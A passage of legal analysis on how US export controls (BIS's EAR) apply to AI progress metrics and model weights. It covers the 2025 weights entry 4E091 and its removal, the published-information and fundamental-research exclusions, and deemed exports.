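BIS has continued to focus on hardware since August. In an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, it tightened controls on advanced chips and on data centers that give Chinese companies remote access to them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also added license requirements on advanced computing items, and the related software and technology, destined for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so technology for developing an AI chip now needs a license for more destinations. The title of BIS's announcement (2026) refers to remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology", where "technology" has its everyday meaning. The announcement describes controls on access to chips and servers, not on training methods.

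### What EAR99 status means in practice

The attribution table for an ordinary commercial model is EAR99 because no entry on the control list covers it. If the recipient and the intended use raised no other problem, the company could email its data proportions and learning-rate values to a start-up in Beijing without a license, though it would have strong commercial reasons not to.

Restrictions based on destination matter least often among those that still apply to EAR99 technology. An exporter generally needs a license to send EAR99 technology to Cuba, North Korea or the embargoed Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. Treasury Department sanctions also apply to exports to Iran.

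Restrictions on use can apply in many more countries, and they usually depend on what the exporter knows. If a company knew that a foreign laboratory wanted the attribution table for a model that would design missiles or chemical weapons, it might need a license even though the table is EAR99. BIS also restricts exports of any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology, to military intelligence organizations in China and several other countries. A general suspicion that AI could one day have military uses does not trigger these rules.

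The most likely obstacle for an AI company is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that face additional license requirements. For many of these organizations, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR. A company would then need a license to share its attribution table with a listed Chinese AI laboratory, but could send the same table to an unlisted Chinese laboratory without one.

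A recipient's ownership can also matter. Under the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, BIS extended Entity List requirements to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. BIS then suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, under a trade deal with China, as Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) scheduled the requirements to return the next day. An exporter therefore has to check the current rule and the recipient's owners as well as its name.

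Because of these restrictions, it matters whether a metric is EAR99 or not technology at all. The speedup multiplier is not an item, so the Entity List's rules on items do not prevent a company from telling a listed laboratory that its research is 1.8 times as fast. The efficiency series is probably not technology, but if it is, it is EAR99, and sending it to the same laboratory could be a violation. Before sharing such a series abroad in confidence, a cautious company would screen the recipient as if the series were EAR99.

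## The 2025 control on model weights and its removal

For 22 months, entry 4E091 on the control list covered a product of AI research, the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). BIS created the entry in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025. No other entry has come as close to AI research, so the wording of 4E091 is a good guide to what BIS would include in a control on this field and what it would leave out.

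### What 4E091 covered

The one-line entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". BIS defined parameters as any values learned during training and noted that they are also called model weights. Operations are the calculations a computer performs during training.

BIS explained how to count training operations. In a simple layer of a neural network, each weight takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when a piece of data passes forward through the model. It takes four more when the training program works backward to adjust the weights. Training therefore takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. A model with one trillion weights, all in layers of this kind, would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data.

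The rule limited a company's ability to stay under the threshold by having one model write the training data for the next. If more than 10% of the new model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the company had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the company had to add the operations used to train that model too. Suppose a company spent 6 × 10²⁵ operations training a new model, mostly on unpublished text written by an older model with unpublished weights that had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Neither model would reach the threshold alone, but the new model's total would be at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

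BIS counted operations because it considered training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because a lower one would have achieved little. Developers had already stored less advanced models worldwide, and foreign developers offered similar ones. BIS also said it would consider better measures of capability if they became available.

### Open models and models no better than them

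BIS excluded published weights from the control, as it generally does with published information. It thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, researchers could use them to study safety, and small companies could use them to build specialized products such as translation tools.

BIS also saw little point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download a better one. It therefore exempted closed models below a moving threshold, the number of operations that a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model. BIS measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and said that later improvements in methods should not lower the threshold, so that an exempt model would not lose its exemption. At first the threshold probably made no difference, because BIS knew of no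 open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In the preamble, which explains the rule but is not binding, BIS described this exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The binding text instead compared the computing power used in training, which does not always match how capable a model is. Suppose the floor was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company had secret methods twice as efficient as the published ones. If it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the result would match what others could achieve with 4 × 10²⁶. The model would be better than the best open one and still exempt. The test did not use the company's own efficiency figures, which are the kind of data in the efficiency series.

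Another exemption let companies train published open weights further and keep the result private, as long as the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the floor, whichever was higher. (BIS gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵ in the preamble, but the binding text has 2.5 × 10²⁵.) If the floor was 2 × 10²⁶, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵. A company that took an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and added 4 × 10²⁵ would remain exempt, but if it added 6 × 10²⁵, the new weights would fall under 4E091.

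An exporter could decide for itself whether its model was below the floor, relying on BIS's guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS for a classification.

### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, but made an exception for organizations in 18 allied destinations, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The exception did not apply if the organization or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside those destinations and the United States. An American company could therefore send weights to its London office without a license, but not to an Indian company's London subsidiary.

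Companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 destinations could also receive weights at their sites in most other countries if they stored them in a facility that met certain security guidelines. This permission did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Showing the weights to a foreign employee inside the United States could also have counted as an export, but BIS waived the license requirement for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 destinations. For example, a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could work with the weights without a license. Without the waiver, American AI companies might have needed licenses for many of their researchers.

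The preamble is an unreliable guide to how BIS would have judged license applications. BIS wrote in one passage that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights, and in another that it would presume approval for the allied destinations. The binding text contains only a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, outside the United States and the 18 destinations.

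BIS also extended the control to weights trained abroad if the developer used certain advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. However, it added no restrictions on using a model through an app or over the internet, consistent with its older position on remotely hosted software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has not regarded using such software as an export if the user cannot download it or obtain code or controlled technology.

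Because of this gap, a laboratory in a country that could not receive a model's weights could still pay to use the model, test it and publish the scores. With enough tests of successive models, it could estimate how fast the developer was advancing. BIS allowed this access so that people around the world could benefit from advanced models without holding the weights.

### Numbers as yardsticks

None of the five sample disclosures would have fallen under 4E091, because none of them contains a model's weights. A success rate measures a model's output but, unlike a weight, does not help determine it. The learning rates in the attribution table affect training, but researchers normally choose them in advance, so the model does not learn them. If the company's software adjusted data proportions automatically, a regulator might have argued that they were "learned during training", but they would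 still be settings of the training process and not weights in the finished model.

BIS relied heavily on numbers to decide which weights needed a license, but it did not control the numbers themselves. A company could have announced without a license that it had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Similarly, BIS does not control announcements of a memory chip's layer count.

BIS published its own forecast of AI progress in the rule, where foreign governments could read it. The rule capped the computing power that certain approved data center companies could install in each foreign country at 633 million units in early 2025, rising eightfold to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS had studied how fast the largest computing clusters were likely to grow, and it set the caps about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

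BIS can control test results explicitly when it wants to. In the same document, it reprinted the encryption entry 5E002, including an existing note that the entry covers "technical data resulting from procedures carried out to evaluate" how a product implements listed security functions. This note is some of the best evidence for a broad reading of "technology", because it shows BIS accepts that at least some evaluation results can qualify.

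The results in the encryption note differ from a speedup multiplier, however, because a security evaluation can record how a particular product's design protects its data and where that protection fails. If BIS had added a similar note to 4E091, the note might have covered a confidential study of how one model's components affected its performance. It would have been a poor fit for the multiplier, which does not evaluate any product's functions.

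### Whether the reasons for controlling weights apply to metrics

BIS argued that weights were indispensable because a rival might obtain or reverse engineer a model's architecture and code, but the model's output would be meaningless without trained weights.

In the preamble, BIS also described AI models as software programs. This supports the argument that weights are technology because the software needs them to run, although BIS did not set out that reasoning. The argument does not extend to progress metrics, because running a model does not require them.

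Weights are also costly to produce. BIS noted that developing an advanced model takes vast quantities of data and thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Someone who steals the weights gets the benefit of that spending in one file. Some progress metrics are expensive too. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic before publishing their multiplier, and an efficiency series can rest on many costly training runs. But a rival that obtains either metric still has to pay for its own research. The attribution table would save it much more.

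BIS was most concerned about the risk of copying. Anyone who steals a model's weights can send them around the world almost instantly, and BIS warned that a terrorist organization could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. A thief could also remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as developing biological weapons.

A speedup multiplier is even easier to copy than model weights, since a person can remember it and repeat it over the phone. That is a weak reason to control it, because ease of copying matters only if the copy does harm. The harm from a leaked metric also fades faster than the harm from stolen weights, which still work two years later. A figure of "twice as fast" from October 2026 would be of limited help to a rival trying to judge the same company's speed in 2028.

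The comparison between model weights and progress metrics is imperfect because the reasons for controlling them differ. BIS was worried mainly about what people could do with a model, such as designing weapons or attacking computer networks. A government that wanted to hide progress metrics would worry instead that rivals would adjust their strategy after learning how far ahead or behind they were. BIS did not address that concern in its arguments for 4E091, so those arguments neither support a control on metrics nor show that one would be pointless.

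### The know-how that BIS left alone

Of the five disclosures, the attribution table best fits BIS's reasoning, because it is expensive to produce, easy to copy and directly useful for building a model. The rule did not control this kind of know-how, although BIS knew that methods mattered. BIS explained that open models were behind partly because "proprietary algorithmic advances" let closed developers achieve more with the same computing power, which is the advantage the efficiency series measures.

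BIS considered weights more valuable than architecture and supporting code because those are often public or easier to reverse engineer than weights are to train. That reason applies less well to secret training methods. BIS could fall back on its chip controls for those methods, because a rival that had learned how to build an advanced model would still need thousands of advanced chips to train it.

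This works against a rival with hardly any chips, but less well against one with half the chips it needs, because better methods could make up the shortfall. BIS would have required a license for the missing chips but not for the methods.

Because BIS listed the weights as technology (group E), the general entry for computer know-how, 4E001, did not automatically cover the know-how for training them. 4E001 applies to many listed computers (group A) and programs (group D) but not to other listed technology. If BIS had listed the most advanced models as software, under a number such as 4D091, 4E001 as written would also have covered any technology "required" to develop them.

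Even that might not have been enough to control the attribution table. "Required" technology must be peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level, and the level in 4E091 was an amount of training compute, not a test score. Know-how for running a huge cluster of chips without interruption helps a company reach 10²⁶ operations, but a better learning-rate schedule helps it get the same performance from fewer operations, which could even keep a model below the threshold. To control efficient methods, a regulator would have to base the threshold on performance, as in the invented entry for models scoring 80 or more.

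### How the control ended

ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after May 2025, when many accounts say the AI Diffusion Rule ended. For example, the law firm Akin Gump titled its summary of that month's announcement *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

| Period | Status of 4E091 |
|---|---|
| January 13 to May 14, 2025 | In effect, but exporters did not have to comply yet |
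| May 15, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | Still in effect, but BIS had said it would not enforce it |
| From November 19, 2026 | Removed |

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department published a press release on its website that "announced" the rule's rescission. GAO later pointed out that a PDF version dated May 12 said "initiated" instead. "Initiated" was more accurate, because Commerce had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", but had not yet issued the regulation needed to repeal it.

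In early 2026, BIS made one attempt to rescind what it had described in the government's regulatory agenda as "portions" of the 2025 changes. Outsiders could not be sure that these included the weights entry. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). It withdrew the rule on March 13, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

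By then, GAO was examining the May 2025 press release at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress and GAO before the rules can take effect, which gives Congress a chance to reject them. Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step toward repeal and not a rule. It also acknowledged that the 2025 framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was complete.

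In its decision of May 12, 2026, GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final and stated that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. But it found that the blanket non-enforcement policy was final and was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance. For example, a company that sent 4E091 weights to an Indian customer without a license in 2025 would have violated a requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by letter.

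BIS removed 4E091 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim rule on chips and data centers published on November 19, 2026 (91 FR 74970, as cited by Gayed). According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept some provisions from 2025: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on certain foreign-made chips. The removal has already taken effect, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

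BIS said in its summary of the new rule that the repeal formalized the decision announced in May 2025 and that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The summary contains no separate reason for removing the weights entry, and BIS's press announcement did not mention weights. BIS had criticized the framework as a whole, most of which concerned chips, and removed the weights entry along with the rest. The repeal is therefore poor evidence that BIS now considers weights harmless or doubts that they can be technology.

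The weights of the most advanced closed models, if they are technology, are now generally EAR99, like the attribution table. The control list no longer covers even the finished product of frontier AI research, so it would be strange to read an existing entry as covering a measurement of the pace of that research.

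## Published information and fundamental research

Once technology is published, it is outside the EAR, so the control list and the restrictions on EAR99 technology no longer apply to it. For example, a company would usually need a license to email its attribution table to a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, but it could post the same table on its public website without one, even though the laboratory could read it there.

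### What counts as published

The definition is in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software is published when the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS lists five ways to publish:

1. Offering subscriptions to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the information.
2. Placing documents in a library or another collection that is open to the public.
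3. Distributing the information without limit at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend.
4. Distributing it without limit in any other form, including on a public website.
5. Submitting a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to certain people, with the intention of making it public if they accept it. These people include co-authors, editors, reviewers and the organizers of open conferences.

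In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that these are examples, not a complete list. It also said that copyright does not count as a restriction on dissemination, so a company can publish a report and still forbid others to reprint it.

Only the fifth example covers information that the public cannot see yet. Under it, a company could send an unreleased figure to a British newspaper editor if it intended the newspaper to print the figure. The example would not cover sending the figure to a British investor.

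The exclusion for published information applies only if the public can obtain the information itself, so wide use is not enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the exclusion covers software that has been "widely disseminated", and suggests that this gave Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the June 2026 order. That is doubtful, because Anthropic's customers could use the restricted models but could not download the weights or pass them on.

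Under 2016 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a doctoral thesis is not published if a university holds it but has not made it readily available in its library. A conference can count as open even if attendance is by invitation, as long as the organizers choose people for their scientific or technical competence, let them take notes, and charge no more than a fee reasonably related to the cost of the event. A briefing for a company's largest shareholders would not meet these conditions.

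The exclusion covers only unclassified information, meaning information that the government has not classified under Executive Order 13526 or a similar order. That order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A company's own speedup multiplier is therefore normally unclassified, although an intelligence agency could classify its own estimate of the same number.

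### Announcing a figure and sharing it in confidence

A company that posts technology on its website publishes it and makes it available abroad at the same moment. Unpublished technology may be subject to the EAR, and the definition alone does not make clear whether the first posting is an export that needs a license.

BIS's guidance settles this in the company's favor. One question is whether a researcher needs a license to send a paper to a foreign journal, when the paper is on a subject for which exports to every country except Canada need a license. BIS answers no, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The answer does not depend on where the researcher works. The guidance also states that the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information".

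The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this position knowing that people might exploit it. One commenter on its 2015 proposal noted that a company could apparently remove its technology from the EAR by publishing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because a website can be obscure and a page might stay up only briefly. BIS confirmed in 2016 that published technology is not subject to the EAR, and added no minimum publication period or test of the publisher's motives.

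In 2015, the State Department proposed a stricter rule for arms data that would have required government authorization before anyone put such data in the public domain. Thirty commenters complained to BIS about that proposal, and BIS answered that its own definition had no such requirement.

A company may therefore publish its own unclassified technology without asking BIS, unless one of the exceptions for encryption software and firearm files applies. Other obligations can still restrict publication. A government contract might require the company to submit papers for review, and an employee who publishes an employer's secrets might be sued.

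The success-rate table is probably not technology at all. BIS's guidance strengthens that view by stating that information on an item's basic function or purpose is not technology, which removes some of the doubt BIS created when it dropped that exclusion from its rules. BIS also considers that a specification giving only size, weight and performance requirements "likely would not meet the definition". If the table did count as technology and was EAR99, much would depend on how it was disclosed.

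| Recipient | Company posts the table on its public website | Company sends the table in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary British partner | No license | Normally no license |
| Chinese laboratory whose Entity List entry covers all items | No license | License required |
| Company in Cuba | No license | License generally required |

If BIS added success-rate tables to the control list, the British partner might need a license too, but the middle column would stay the same. The company could avoid applying for a license by publishing the table first and then sending the Chinese laboratory a link. But if it emailed the table on Monday and published it on Tuesday, the email would still have been an export of unpublished technology.

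This result looks perverse for a government that wants to protect a technological lead, because the company needs permission to tell one foreign laboratory but not to tell all of them. One reason, which BIS gives in its guidance on patents, is that export controls cannot restrict access to information in a public patent, since anyone can obtain it and pass it on. That explains why BIS doesn't control information after publication, but not why it allows the first publication. Free speech and the benefits of open research are better reasons for that.

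Companies have commercial reasons to keep valuable know-how secret, which limits how much the exclusion weakens export controls. Few AI developers would publish their best learning-rate schedule just to avoid applying for a license. Those reasons are weaker for progress metrics. A company that announces that AI has doubled its research speed may attract investors and staff without revealing its methods. OpenAI already publishes such figures voluntarily. Progress metrics are therefore more likely than technical know-how to be published and so fall outside the EAR.

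### Partial, leaked and paid-for information

Companies often publish only part of a result. BIS treats patents as public only "to the extent" that they disclose the information, and the same approach makes sense for a report. If a company published its attribution table without the data proportions and learning-rate values, the factors of 1.25 and 1.6 would be outside the EAR. The unpublished values would remain subject to the EAR, and the company could need a license to email them to a listed laboratory.

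Readers can sometimes calculate a figure that a company has left out. Suppose it announced only that its methods had become twice as efficient and that the new data mix had contributed a factor of 1.25. Anyone could divide 2 by 1.25 to find that the rest of the gain was a factor of 1.6. BIS has no rule on such inferences, but it would be hard to argue that the 1.6 figure was still secret. The learning-rate schedule itself would remain unpublished, because nobody can calculate it from the factor.

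Publishing a headline number does not publish the data behind it either. When Anthropic described its speedup as less than twofold, it published an upper limit but not its central estimate. METR published its twofold multiplier but not the redacted evidence. If any of that evidence is technology, Anthropic has to treat it like any other unpublished technology, however widely newspapers have reported the multiplier.

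Leaks are harder to classify because the definition does not specify who must make the information available. A commenter on BIS's 2015 proposal noted that the definition did not seem to address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". In its 2016 final rule, BIS agreed and said only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases.

That answer can be read in two ways. Under the first reading, a leaked figure is published once the public can freely obtain it, no matter who posted it. Under the second, only the owner, or someone with the owner's permission, can publish it. The first fits the wording better, since the test is whether the public has access. It also fits BIS's reasoning about patents, because the government cannot make a figure secret again by requiring a license for it. But BIS has not clearly adopted either reading, so a company whose attribution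 table appeared on an anonymous website would take a risk by then emailing the table to foreign partners.

If an employee secretly sent the table to one foreign competitor, it would remain unpublished because the public still would not have it. Under a provision BIS added in 2016, anyone who uses a password or other means to cause a release of technology needs the same authorization as an exporter. BIS explained that when someone breaks into a database, the hacker, not the unwitting victim, is responsible for the release.

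A subscriber-only report can count as published, but only if anyone who wants a subscription can buy one. BIS sets no maximum price. (Its rule that a fee must be reasonably related to costs appears in the guidance on conferences.) A newsletter of AI efficiency figures that anyone could buy for $10,000 a year could therefore qualify. It would not qualify if its publisher refused to sell to competitors, sold only to approved investors or made subscribers promise not to repeat the figures.

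### Encryption software and firearm files

BIS can narrow the exclusion by changing its regulations, and it has kept two exceptions in § 734.7.

The first concerns encryption software in control list entry 5D002, which remains subject to the EAR even after publication. However, publicly available object code (the version a computer runs) is not subject to the EAR if the corresponding source code (the version programmers write) meets the criteria in § 742.15(b). Those criteria include notifying the government about source code that uses non-standard cryptography.

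The exception goes back to November 1996, when President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption software from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Control List. BIS had published answers explaining how people could publish technology without a license, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) contains a warning that these answers did not apply to the transferred software. The reason, according to Clinton's order, was that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, not because of any information it contained, and that exporting it could harm national security even if similar products were available abroad.

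According to a note in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in an electronic file is. A reader can learn the same things from both, but a computer can use the file immediately.

The second exception covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), if the firearm or part falls under certain control list entries. Someone must have posted the software or technology on the internet as a file in a format such as AMF, which describes shapes for 3D printers, or G-code, which gives instructions to machine tools. The file must also be "ready for insertion" into a machine that can make the firearm or part.

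BIS created this exception in January 2020, when it took over controls on many firearms from the State Department. People had been fighting in court for years over whether anyone could post files for 3D-printed guns online. Under BIS's ordinary definition, posting the files would have removed them from control. BIS was concerned that the files would spread worldwide and that governments would not be able to see who was making or using the guns.

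BIS later extended the exception when it tightened its firearms rules in April 2024. The January 2024 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) lists only one firearms entry, 0A501, and the April rule added three more. BIS's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* later rescinded that rule but kept its new control list entries, and the exception still refers to them.

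These exceptions are good evidence that BIS could add a third by regulation, but much weaker evidence that it should add one for progress metrics. In both cases, BIS was trying to control a file that a machine can use directly. A person could publish an article about how a gun's receiver works without triggering the firearms exception. A speedup multiplier is even further from what that exception covers, since a machine can't use "1.8 times as fast" to carry out a task. Of the sample disclosures, only the attribution table comes close to being such a file. If a company posted its learning-rate values as a configuration file that training software could load, the analogy with G-code would be fairly good.

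There is a similar argument about open-weight models. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that BIS left published weights out of its 2025 control, but that whether a model qualified for this exclusion depended on its license terms. In August 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the Trump administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

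The June 2026 order revived the question of what export controls can do about AI models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "but only at the right chokepoints". Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is more optimistic about a ban, because users must download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on a cloud company's servers, and US law can reach those services.

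Even if that is right for weights, it does not apply to metrics. A large model takes up a lot of storage and needs powerful chips, so a government can still regulate some companies after the model is published. But a reader can remember a multiplier or put it in a text message. An effective control on a metric would have to apply before the company announced it, and BIS currently imposes no such control. A ban on announcing a figure would probably be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing weights, because a sentence is clearly speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

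### Fundamental research

Researchers usually discuss results with colleagues long before they publish. BIS allows for this in § 734.8, which excludes technology and software that come from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. A university physicist can therefore describe last week's experiment to a visiting foreign scientist before publishing the paper.

Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that researchers normally publish and share widely with others in their field. They must also not have accepted any proprietary or national security limits on sharing the results. The idea comes from a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189. BIS adopted a shorter definition in 2016 and added mathematics.

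The exclusion can apply to companies as well as universities. BIS states in its guidance that fundamental research also takes place in industry, and that the exclusion depends on the intent and freedom to publish. METR's study of time horizons is a good candidate, because METR tested public models and published the results. A company that calculates the median spending of its own staff is less obviously doing "research in science, engineering, or mathematics".

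Most internal research at an AI company does not qualify as fundamental research, because the company can decide to keep the results secret and so its researchers are not free to publish. Under an older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), corporate research counted as fundamental only "at such time and to the extent that" the researchers were free to make the results public. BIS dropped this paragraph in 2016 when it merged the rules for different institutions, but it did not intend to change the scope of the exclusion.

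The effect of a company's review before publication depends on its purpose. Research can remain fundamental if the company reviews a paper only to check that it does not compromise patent rights, and the review causes only a temporary delay. It can also remain fundamental if a sponsor checks only that the researchers have not inadvertently included confidential information that it gave them. If the company also uses the review to decide whether to keep the new results as trade secrets, any of those results that are technology are subject to the EAR in the meantime.

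BIS illustrates this with a researcher in a corporate laser laboratory who wants to compare results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. The researcher may need a license to share the results if the company can still withhold them. Once the company clears all the information for publication, the researcher can share it before the paper appears, provided the researcher intends to publish it.

The same rule would apply to the efficiency series if it counted as technology. Suppose an AI company's researchers finish the series in October, and the company reviews it until December to decide what competitors should see. It then clears the January and October figures but withholds those for April and July. All four figures are subject to the EAR until December. After that, the researchers can discuss the January and October figures with anyone while they prepare their paper, but the April and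 July figures remain subject to the EAR. Similarly, BIS's guidance says that when researchers remove sensitive details from their own papers, only those details become subject to the EAR.

If a researcher properly shared results while intending to publish them, a later decision to withhold them would not make that conversation a violation, but the company might need a license to share them again. Withheld results can also qualify for the exclusion later, once every restriction on publishing them has expired or the company has lifted it.

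The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. If a company shares its secret training recipe with a university for a joint project and keeps the right to block its publication, the recipe is subject to the EAR when the company shares it. If the university may publish the recipe freely, the EAR do not apply to the transfer.

In its work at Anthropic, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, so the twofold multiplier had a reasonable claim to be the result of fundamental research even before November 5. Anthropic's internal data had no such claim, because Anthropic could redact it. METR could try to rely on the rule that research can remain fundamental when a sponsor reviews it to protect confidential information the sponsor supplied, but that rule does not cover the information the sponsor removes. Any technology in the redacted passages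 is therefore still subject to the EAR, and METR's staff would have to consider export rules before discussing those passages with a foreign colleague.

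## When sharing a metric counts as an export

Controlled, unpublished technology needs a license only when someone exports it or passes it on. An engineer in San Francisco can show her company's efficiency series to an American colleague there without a license from BIS. If the colleague works in London, or is a Brazilian citizen on a US work visa, the engineer may need one.

To see how the export rules would apply to a metric, suppose BIS added the efficiency series to the control list and required a license for every country except Canada, with no license exceptions.

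### Sending, showing and passing on

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the relevant acts in 15 CFR 734.13 to 734.16.

| Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Export | The company emails the series from San Francisco to its London office |
| Deemed export | An engineer in San Francisco shows it to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa |
| Reexport | The London office emails it to Paris |
| Deemed reexport | The London office shows it to a Brazilian colleague in London |
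| In-country transfer | The London office gives it to another British company |

American technology stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so the London office has to follow the rules too.

Exports include sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives the example of transmitting non-public data electronically to someone who will receive it abroad. In 2016, BIS declined to add "release" to this part of the definition, because a release is a separate concept. Sending an unencrypted file of non-public data to a server in London is therefore an export even if no one opens it.

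Whether sharing technology counts as a deemed export or deemed reexport depends on who receives it. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected individual, such as a refugee who meets certain conditions. A Chinese citizen with a green card is therefore not a foreign person, but a British citizen on a work visa is. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there.

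The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Its *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain. An American company should treat her as British, even when she visits the United States. Under the invented control, a Brazilian who had since become a permanent resident of Canada could see the series without a license.

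### What a number reveals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts an inspection as a release only if it actually reveals technology or source code, because a visitor can walk past a chipmaking machine and still have no idea how to build one. In its 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

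Unlike a machine, a number has no hidden workings, so someone who glances at "1.8 times as fast" on a whiteboard learns everything written there. If the figure itself were controlled technology, that glance would be enough for a release. The point about potential access would still help the company, since a foreign employee who could open a page of metrics but never did would have learned nothing.

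The harder question is whether sharing a figure also releases the technology behind it. For example, if BIS controlled training methods but not progress metrics, would a company release its methods by showing someone the efficiency series?

A specialist could learn something from the four values, 100, 79, 63 and 50. Each is about 79% of the one before, so if the trend continued, the company would need about 40 units by the following January. The steady decline suggests frequent modest improvements, though a few larger ones at regular intervals would produce the same pattern. If the values had been 100, 98, 52 and 50, the specialist would know that almost all of the gain came between April and July. She could then check whom the company had hired and what its researchers had published around that time.

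That might give her a few good guesses, but she could not confirm any of them from the series. The same results can also produce very different figures, so a reader who has only the final figure cannot even work out the results behind it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

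The rule on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, supports this view. Giving a foreign person in the United States controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving that person object code is not. Harvard Law Review notes that engineers can reverse engineer source code from object code, although this is difficult and inefficient. It uses the comparison to discuss whether remote use of an AI model is an export. The argument is stronger for the efficiency series, because object code contains the program's logic in a form that is hard to read, while the series doesn't contain the training methods at all.

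This comparison would not help a company if BIS listed the series itself, because the exclusion covers object code, not technology. The exclusion also applies only to deemed exports, so a company that emails controlled object code to London has still exported software.

### Foreign researchers at the company

If the head of research read the listed series aloud to 300 employees in San Francisco, that would be an oral exchange with every foreign person in the room, and therefore a deemed export to each of their countries. The company would need licenses before the meeting for all of them except those who count as Canadian.

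The EAR do not regulate hiring, so the company could employ these people without a license but would need one to tell them the figures. In its FAQs, BIS justifies reviewing such cases by arguing that working side by side is the most effective way to disclose sensitive know-how. That argument applies better to design methods, which people often learn by watching colleagues, than to numbers. BIS sometimes requires a "technology control plan", with measures such as information security, staff screening and training. Such a plan could limit who opened the file, but stopping someone from repeating a figure in conversation would be much harder.

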